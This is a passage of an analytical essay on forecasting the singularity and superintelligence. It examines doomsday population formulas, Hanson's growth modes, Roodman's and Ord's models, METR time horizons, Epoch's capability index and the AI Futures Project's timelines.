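| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | It is likely if certain conditions hold (Bostrom) |
| Sceptics | Long-range prediction is impossible or not worth attempting (Boden, Acemoglu) | Long-range prediction makes sense, but transformationalists use the wrong model (Modis) |

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge is the clearest example of strong belief in a coming singularity. In 1983 he argued that we could be more certain of the singularity than of the processes that would bring it about, which he called unpredictable and unimportant. Ten years later he proposed some mechanisms, including competition. He argued that the rewards of building superintelligent machines are so great that people will do anything to be first. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's effects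 to the next ten years.

Fisher and Severini say that everyone in the debate must answer three questions, none of which science can settle:

1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
2. Over what span of time should people look for trends and make predictions?
3. Will innovation speed up, stay steady or stagnate? They treat this as a race between new ideas and the bottlenecks that hold progress back.

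The first question matters less if a forecaster defines superintelligence by what it can do, as Google DeepMind's report does. The philosopher John Searle denied that a computer could understand anything just by running a program, and perhaps no experiment will ever settle whether he was right, but the forecaster needs to know only whether a system outperforms the experts. The second question is a real choice of method, although people can compare how forecasts made by different methods turned out. The third is at least partly a matter of measurement, since economists can track research effort and its results.

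Fisher and Severini's most interesting claim is that some writers who reject teleology still think teleologically. Kurzweil is openly teleological and calls the Singularity humanity's destiny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects such arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relies on surveys in which experts expected human-level AI by about the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini suspect that singularity thinking had already influenced the respondents. One survey had a response rate of only 31 per cent, and about 68 per cent of its respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters.

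This is a good reason to distrust the survey, but it is weak evidence of teleology. People may attend a conference on advanced AI because they expect advanced AI soon, and they may expect that because of what they know about computers. Fisher and Severini don't show why the respondents chose their dates. Even if some had borrowed a date from Kurzweil, the fault would lie in their evidence, and they could have done so without believing that history has a goal.

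The charge better fits DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he doesn't appeal to a cosmic purpose, but Fisher and Severini argue that he treats technology itself as having an inevitable fate. They acknowledge that he also cites demand, falling costs and companies' incentives. These ordinary causes can make an outcome likely but not inevitable, because demand can fall and governments can change incentives.

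Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. If enough powerful competitors think human-level AI is coming, each has a reason to race to build it, and the race may bring it about. This is another way AI differs from an eclipse, whose timing doesn't depend on what astronomers announce.

### Forecasts that need no purpose

Bostrom's position, as Fisher and Severini describe it, contains a reply to most of these objections. In a 2009 paper he set two conditions for a "posthuman" future: that current trends in technology continue, and that superintelligence is technically feasible. He thought both were likely but not certain. Such a forecast has the same structure as Popper's account of eclipses, with a conditional prediction and a separate judgement about whether the conditions will hold, except that here the judgement has to be a probability.

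Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI spending and chip supply will keep growing until 2040 without a ban or a major war. If that happens, the forecaster gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then, citing a mechanism such as AI systems taking over research. If it doesn't, the chance is 10 per cent. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34 per cent. Critics can challenge each number, but none depends on history having a purpose or on what came before intelligence in a list of stages.

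Such a forecast only requires growth to last long enough to reach the threshold. Fisher and Severini count perpetual exponential growth among the things a transformationalist must defend, but the forecast doesn't depend on it. It does depend on the mechanism continuing to work in conditions that nobody has yet observed. Popper usefully advises forecasters to try to imagine what would make the trend disappear, and then find out whether that is happening.

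## The view that measured growth should replace chosen milestones

Following Popper's advice requires a trend whose underlying conditions are known, and lists of milestones rarely come with any. Some researchers therefore keep the idea of acceleration, or of stages, but apply it to world population or economic output. They then don't have to decide whether the Renaissance counts as one event or three, and later data can show that a formula was wrong, as has already happened with the most famous one.

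### Von Foerster's doomsday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual equation for a population of N individuals, dN/dt = aN, where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. In most animals a falls as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food, and the result is a logistic curve. The three, who worked in an electrical engineering department, thought humans might differ. People communicate, so they can act together against nature, and a larger population may improve its own conditions of life. They therefore let a rise slowly with N, as a = a₀N^(1/k), and the rest is algebra:

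1. Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).
2. Separating N from t and integrating gives kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t), where t₀ is a constant.
3. The left side shrinks to zero only as N becomes infinite, so t₀ is the singularity date.
4. Solving for N gives N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k.

They fitted the last equation to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit gave K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, and they chose Friday the 13th. Because k is close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola that Korotayev later fitted to milestones.

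The date was partly a joke, but they used it to argue for birth control. They reasoned that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations, so overcrowding would kill people before hunger did. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

The date passed three weeks ago, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The table compares the original formula's results with United Nations mid-year population estimates.

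| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 | 270% |

In 1970 there were more people than the formula gives. (The version Korotayev uses matches that year better because its constant is about a fifth larger.) The growth rate departed from the formula before the totals did. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's (2020) study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports that the rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since halved. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, but by the 1970s the population was so far above the formula's totals that it did not fall below them until the mid-1990s.

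The formula worked for so long because, for most of history, people who had more food had more children, which sustained the feedback between population and invention. That loop broke when richer parents chose smaller families. Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his study, that the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation he adopts is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. If so, technology helped to end the acceleration in growth.

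Limits on how often women can give birth would have ended the trend soon afterwards anyway. For the population to grow by 16 per cent in 2020, every woman of childbearing age would have had to give birth about twice in three years.

### Hanson's growth modes

When the economist Robin Hanson measured output instead of population, the stages reappeared. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world product as a series of growth modes, periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Each new mode starts as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy and eventually outgrows it. His preferred fit has three modes, and he adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier one for comparison.

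| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | |
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

Hanson derived these stages by fitting a model to 54 data points, which is an improvement on choosing milestones by hand. The model's average error is 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2004. However, his model has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has only two or three, so some of the closer fit comes from flexibility.

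Hanson infers the speed of a fourth mode by assuming that the next jump will resemble an earlier one. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three ratios gives new doubling times of 2.3, 1.3 and 2.1 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson puts the doubling time in days. In his illustration, a mode like this first adds noticeably to growth in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

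The date of the next mode is much less certain. One method assumes that each mode ends after the economy has doubled about as many times as it did under an earlier mode. Farming lasted for 7.6 doublings and hunting for 8.9, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. By 2000, the industrial mode had produced more than nine doublings. If it instead lasts for 16, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Another method starts counting only when a mode becomes dominant. Industry becomes dominant in 2020, so 7.6 or 8.9 doublings of 6.3 years each put the next mode at about 2067 or 2075, and 16 doublings put it at about 2120.

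The argument rests on very few cases. World product has gone through only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The third ratio compares brains with economic output, which Hanson admits are not directly comparable. The three ratios agree surprisingly well, but three are too few to show how much the next one might differ. The model also predicts economic growth without specifying its cause. Hanson mainly suggests computers that replace most human labour, but he also mentions nanotechnology.

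Hanson tested the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. His preferred model then gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put industry's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates speeds better than dates. But growth has also been slower than his equation predicted. By 2020, the economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years, whereas in Roodman's data it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Unlike Roodman's data, the series Hanson used adds an allowance for better goods, but that difference seems too small to explain the whole gap.

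Hanson's account of how growth modes begin may be more useful than his dates. If a new mode starts as a small sector that already grows at the future rate, people can look for that sector before it affects the growth of the whole economy. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took roughly a century to double. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that science drives the industrial mode. He also noted that computer hardware was already doubling every one to two years.

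### Output with random shocks

Roodman returned to a single equation but allowed for accidents. He estimated world output from 10,000 BC, when perhaps four million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion. In informal terms, his model is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is output, s sets how much investment adds to growth, and δ is mostly wear and decay. The crucial number is B. If it is zero, growth is exponential, and if it is positive, a larger economy grows faster and the equation has a singularity. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

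The shocks represent events such as plagues. Their effects last because a setback in one century leaves a smaller economy to build on in the next. Roodman ran the model many times from 10,000 BC. In one run, growth exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000.

He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output avoidable in the model, but it hardly did. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion to infinity, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that it never happens. Other choices of data give medians between 2041 and 2060.

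Standard economics offers a reason for such growth. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output a year. In a generation it doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, so all four rise from two units to six. This tripling multiplies output by nine, to 36. Technology has this effect because everyone can use an idea at once, whereas two farmers can't plough the same field. Conventional growth models avoid the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy.

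The range around 2047 is much too narrow to use as a forecast, because it leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given year and simulating the next data point. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, and the four figures since 1990 were all low by comparison with them. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the earlier pattern and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than history would suggest.

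A singularity 28 years away, with B at 0.55, implies growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but growth had averaged about 3.7 per cent since 2000. If growth stays at that rate and the equation doesn't change, the predicted date gets about five months later every year.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because real innovations take time to spread. When he added natural resources to a related model, explosive growth used them up and output collapsed. He takes the result to mean that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it might shoot up, most plausibly through AI, or crash.

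### How much the ancient figures can bear

The long acceleration may also be an artefact of bad data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources behind the claim that growth has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. He found most of the premodern figures extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, one influential set of population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC comes from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He agrees that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. When he fitted a curve to the standard population data up to 1700, the exponent that corresponds to Roodman's B fell between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth.

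Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who discussed the work with Garfinkel, showed how much the evidence for acceleration within the farming era depends on the population estimate for AD 1. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have risen about 13,000-fold before AD 1, which is impossible to reconcile with any estimate, so growth must have sped up. But if the usual figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, from four million people to 400 million in AD 1. That is not wildly above the usual estimates of 170 to 300 million, so the evidence for acceleration largely disappears.

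Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, because three separate exponentials need more adjustable parameters and he thought they fit the data since 1500, which are better than the earlier data, very badly. Garfinkel answered that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ so much that separate growth patterns are quite plausible. He also pointed out that maize and potatoes from the Americas boosted population after 1500 in a way that may never recur. His best guess was that growth in the earlier eras was messier than either model.

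The criticism casts more doubt on the shape of the curve than on the date it predicts. Roodman reran his model with the oldest figures cut to about a third and later ones cut by progressively less, and the median predicted date for the singularity moved only from 2047 to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way moved it to 2043. But both runs assume that the same kind of equation describes growth throughout history. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, there may be no singularity date to estimate.

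A one-off change in growth would not make the future predictable either. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, observes that if industry was a new growth mode, people can ask whether a still faster one might follow. Roodman points out that Hanson's reasoning, applied repeatedly, also ends in a singularity, because each mode would be much shorter than the last. Christiano concludes from the record only that faster growth may or may not come. That is too vague to give a date, but it is a good reason not to assume that growth will stay near its recent rate.

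### Past transitions or the mechanism of self-improvement

Hanson drew on his growth modes in a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could start small, improve itself and overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. The 2013 book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their 2008 exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Hanson thought forecasters should start from the few past events that resemble the arrival of machine intelligence, which were the beginnings of humanity, farming and industry, and trust abstractions that have already explained other cases. Growth sped up enormously each time, but many people contributed to the later transitions, and others copied the results or traded for them. Britain led the Industrial Revolution without leaving everyone else permanently behind. Hanson therefore expected the whole economy to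 speed up together, without any single machine getting far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that such comparisons leave out what caused the earlier changes. Farming and industry gave people better tools and more knowledge, but the human brain, which did the inventing, stayed much the same. An AI that could redesign itself would also improve the mind doing the inventing, and each improvement would help it find the next. He added that evolution produced human intelligence from an ape's brain without a vast increase in brain size or selection pressure. This suggested to him that a modest change in design can greatly increase ability.

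Hanson doubted that intelligence has a few such secrets. He thought a capable mind depends mostly on a huge stock of knowledge and small skills, which no isolated project could build faster than everyone else combined. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s built computer tools partly to build better tools. Engelbart's group produced the mouse but never gained a runaway lead. Yudkowsky thought this proved little, because Engelbart's tools had not changed their users' brains.

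Yudkowsky is right that two or three past transitions can't rule out a new mechanism. But identifying a mechanism isn't enough to predict its speed, because a machine that improves itself could gain less from each round and stop improving, or gain more and accelerate. Neither man had measured which would happen. Even the cautious side expected extraordinary change, since an economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 70 million-fold in a year. The two sides differed mainly over who would have the new abilities and how abruptly they would appear.

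### The time each cycle takes

Ord, in a paper that the research group Forethought published in August 2026, works out what such a feedback loop would need in order to reach a singularity. Economists usually write the loop as

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the AI's capability and r says how strongly capability speeds up further progress. The exponential is the case r = 1 and the simple hyperbola is r = 2, but any value above 1 produces a singularity.

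Recent models derive r from a standard equation for research, dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 if ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth under this equation is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research and A measures how efficiently it uses computing power, the labour is L = CA, where C is the available computing power. Substituting CA for L gives r = 1 + λ − β, so if C stays fixed, a singularity requires only that λ be greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, r is 1.3.

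Ord objects that this treats improvement as continuous, when an AI has to finish designing, training or testing its successor before the successor can help. He calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and each cycle adds A². If a cycle takes a year, capability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year.

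Adding more per cycle can't change this, because only finitely many cycles fit into any period unless they get shorter. Ord proves that a singularity requires two conditions, and that excess on one can't make up for a shortfall on the other:

- The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- Capability must grow without limit as the cycles continue, though the gain in each cycle may shrink.

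If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, however much each cycle adds to capability. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n. But knowing that there is a singularity is little help in predicting timing, because in the second case the cycle times add up to about a hundred years, and capability stays unimpressive for nearly all of them.

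Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. A new chipmaking technology takes decades to develop, and a better training method takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that alone would probably soon stop helping. He therefore thinks an explosion is more likely to involve growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. In one course he finds plausible, growth starts out exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, becomes a much faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

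The minimum cycle time stops capability from becoming infinite, but it may do little to delay superintelligence. Suppose the first cycle takes six months, each later cycle is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, and each doubles capability. Without a minimum, the singularity would come after 60 months. If no cycle can take less than a month, the cycles stop getting shorter after 17 cycles, or about 50 months. By then capability has risen about 131,000-fold, and by month 60 it has risen about 134 million-fold. Whether that amounts to superintelligence depends on what A measures. Ord notes that unlimited efficiency might still leave an AI weak at tasks where nobody can easily check its answers.

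Early measurements can't show whether AI is heading for a singularity. Growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months look like the start of one, but if the rate kept rising by ten points a month, capability would stay finite at every date. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. He also warns that progress could be dangerous without accelerating continuously. If AI made research ten times as fast and then no faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

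## The view that forecasts should rest on trends in AI systems

In Ord's equations, A stands for an AI's capability, but he doesn't specify how to measure it. World output can't serve as the measure, because it would be much the same today whether superintelligence were two years away or forty. Many forecasters therefore use trend forecasts, which extend a series of measurements of AI systems into the future. Of the two best-known series, one tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the other tracks a single score that combines many tests.

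### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which goes roughly as follows:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
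2. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task is two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. Each AI model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.
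5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits an exponential, which gives a doubling time.

The curve in the fourth step has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success, L is the length of the task, H is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When L equals H, p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

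In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, so the fitted curve had no singularity date. METR also rejected a logistic curve, because growth hadn't slowed and, as with Modis's internet forecast, the ceiling was hard to estimate from early data.

In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, which lowered its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new estimate was just inside the old margin of error, which ran from 129 to 211 days. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days.

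By May 2026, the best models were too capable for the larger task set to measure, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

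### One score for many tests

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because every model scores close to zero at first and every good model scores close to 100 per cent later. The research group Epoch AI addresses this by jointly estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty. The expected score is roughly a logistic function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score about 50 per cent.

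The method works because the tests overlap. If one pupil takes an easy exam and a medium one, and another takes the medium exam and a hard one, a teacher can use the medium exam to compare them. In the same way, Epoch can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), even if no single benchmark suits both.

Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which is a little over four months of progress at that rate. The score was above the trend, though Bogaart and colleagues call it just one data point. Small differences in ECI are also uncertain. Epoch puts the chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72 per cent.

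The ECI and METR's time horizon series agree quite well. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five ECI points have corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's doubling time of 131 days. However, both series rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so they could both be wrong in the same way about other kinds of task.

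If the trend in ECI scores continues, the best model will score 200 around September 2028. But no score is defined as superintelligence, and nobody knows what a model that scores 200 could do.

### How far the date moves

Time horizons are easier to interpret, so they make a better worked example. Suppose the best horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would take about 20 months, until July 2028. The table also covers METR's two earlier doubling times (131 and 196 days) and two cases in which the doubling time changes.

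| Doubling time | Horizon reaches one working year | Horizon reaches ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | July 2029 |
| 4.3 months | November 2028 | February 2030 |
| 6.5 months | December 2029 | September 2031 |
| 3.6 months, then each doubling 10% shorter | March 2028 | September 2028 |
| 3.6 months, then each doubling 10% longer | January 2029 | December 2030 |

An error in the starting point matters least. If the true horizon is 20 hours, the dates in the first row move by only 3.6 months. The doubling time matters much more, especially for a distant target. The date for one working year differs by 17 months between the first and third rows, and the date for ten working years differs by 26 months.

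In the fourth row, the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029, because the shrinking doubling times add up to 36 months. An infinite time horizon isn't obviously impossible, since it would only mean that the AI's chance of success stays above 50 per cent however long the task is. A forecaster therefore can't dismiss this row just because it contains an infinity, as one could with von Foerster's formula, which gives an infinite population, an impossible result.

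None of these dates predicts when superintelligence will arrive. An AI that can do a year's worth of programming might still be a poor biologist or negotiator, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### From a trend to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", bridges this gap with a series of milestones:

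- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is one so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
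- A superintelligence is much better than the best humans at such tasks.

The mechanism is the feedback Ord analysed, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The Project's model tracks progress in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for software improvements. It also estimates how much effective compute each milestone needs.

The first version of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) used METR's time horizons to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found two serious problems with this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. First, nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any finite one would be enough. Second, forecasters disagree strongly about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking.

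They therefore prefer a measure called coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder needed an uplift of 20. For uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

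A target for uplift is clearer than one for time horizon, but the starting value is less certain. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In the same calculation, the target is reached in September 2027 if the starting uplift is 4, and in May 2029 if it is 1.2.

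Lifland and colleagues also based a forecast on revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and they extended this trend to the revenue they would expect a company with an Automated Coder to have. Time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. But they chose the inputs for all three methods themselves, and they acknowledge that they might have been subconsciously biased towards the views they already held. The three authors' median dates for an Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, who gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

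### The November update

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier. They did so mainly because they inferred from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. All six authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

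They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher. One extrapolates "research taste", which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
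| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they could underestimate how fast AI will progress. But much of the evidence comes from one company, and some of it from staff reports that the authors think may be too optimistic. Outsiders also can't properly check METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

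The February date deserves the most caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept the model and discarded the simulations that didn't match that speed-up. This is sensible if the model was sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model was wrong, the remaining simulations may be wrong too. They could not determine why its forecast had missed. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later.

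AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, but shifts this large suggest more uncertainty than a single date conveys. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly argues that small changes in the acceleration of an exponential can move the date dramatically. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

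The 35 to 65 per cent also isn't a forecast of superintelligence, because TED-AI only has to match the top experts.

### Why others expect a longer wait

In a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would before 2029 produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. The Project's lowest estimate for TED-AI is 35 per cent, over a period one year shorter. The two targets differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap between the estimates.

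Much of the disagreement between short and long forecasts concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait often accept that this automation is coming. METR's evidence doesn't address their argument that AI companies will then need data from other fields, which takes time to collect however clever the AI researcher is.

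Forecasts for TED-AI can depend heavily on this step. Suppose two forecasters both give a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027. If it does, one gives TED-AI a 70 per cent chance of following before 2028, and the other gives it 15 per cent. Their forecasts for TED-AI before 2028 are then 42 and 9 per cent, although they agree about every trend measured so far.

A second possible obstacle is computing power. AI researchers still have to run experiments, and adding researchers achieves little if they are all waiting for the same chips. Research has already become about twice as fast, mainly through extra labour, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out the strongest version of the objection. But computing power could still run short later, and some improvements may only work in larger models, which need more of it to train. Davidson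 thinks the METR report strongly supports the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderately supports the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused part of the recent acceleration. If so, AI has contributed less than the Project's 1.7-fold figure implies, and the feedback loop is weaker.

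These are good reasons to expect TED-AI some time after a Superhuman AI Researcher. They don't favour 2040 in particular, since a shortage of data or chips might last one year or ten. Erdil's 20 per cent shows that a forecaster with a late median can take an early explosion seriously.

### Tests and real work

Naam questions an earlier step, the assumption that the benchmarks measure the work that matters. He finds that AI used inside Google is 80 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even if real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's, they would be about a year and a half behind.

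Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its contractors are skilled but new to each project, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a threefold gap at OpenAI. METR has also found that AI does worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, and OpenAI's data suggest that this depends on the level of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of its agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting METR's type of curve through the two points for each month gives a rough time horizon:

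| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80 per cent time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80 per cent horizon barely grew. The 80 per cent figures are less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to. METR says that the two horizons have followed very similar trends on its own tasks, but that may not be true of real work. An AI that succeeds half the time is very useful if someone can easily spot the failures. Replacing all the human researchers requires much greater reliability, because nobody would be left to spot them.

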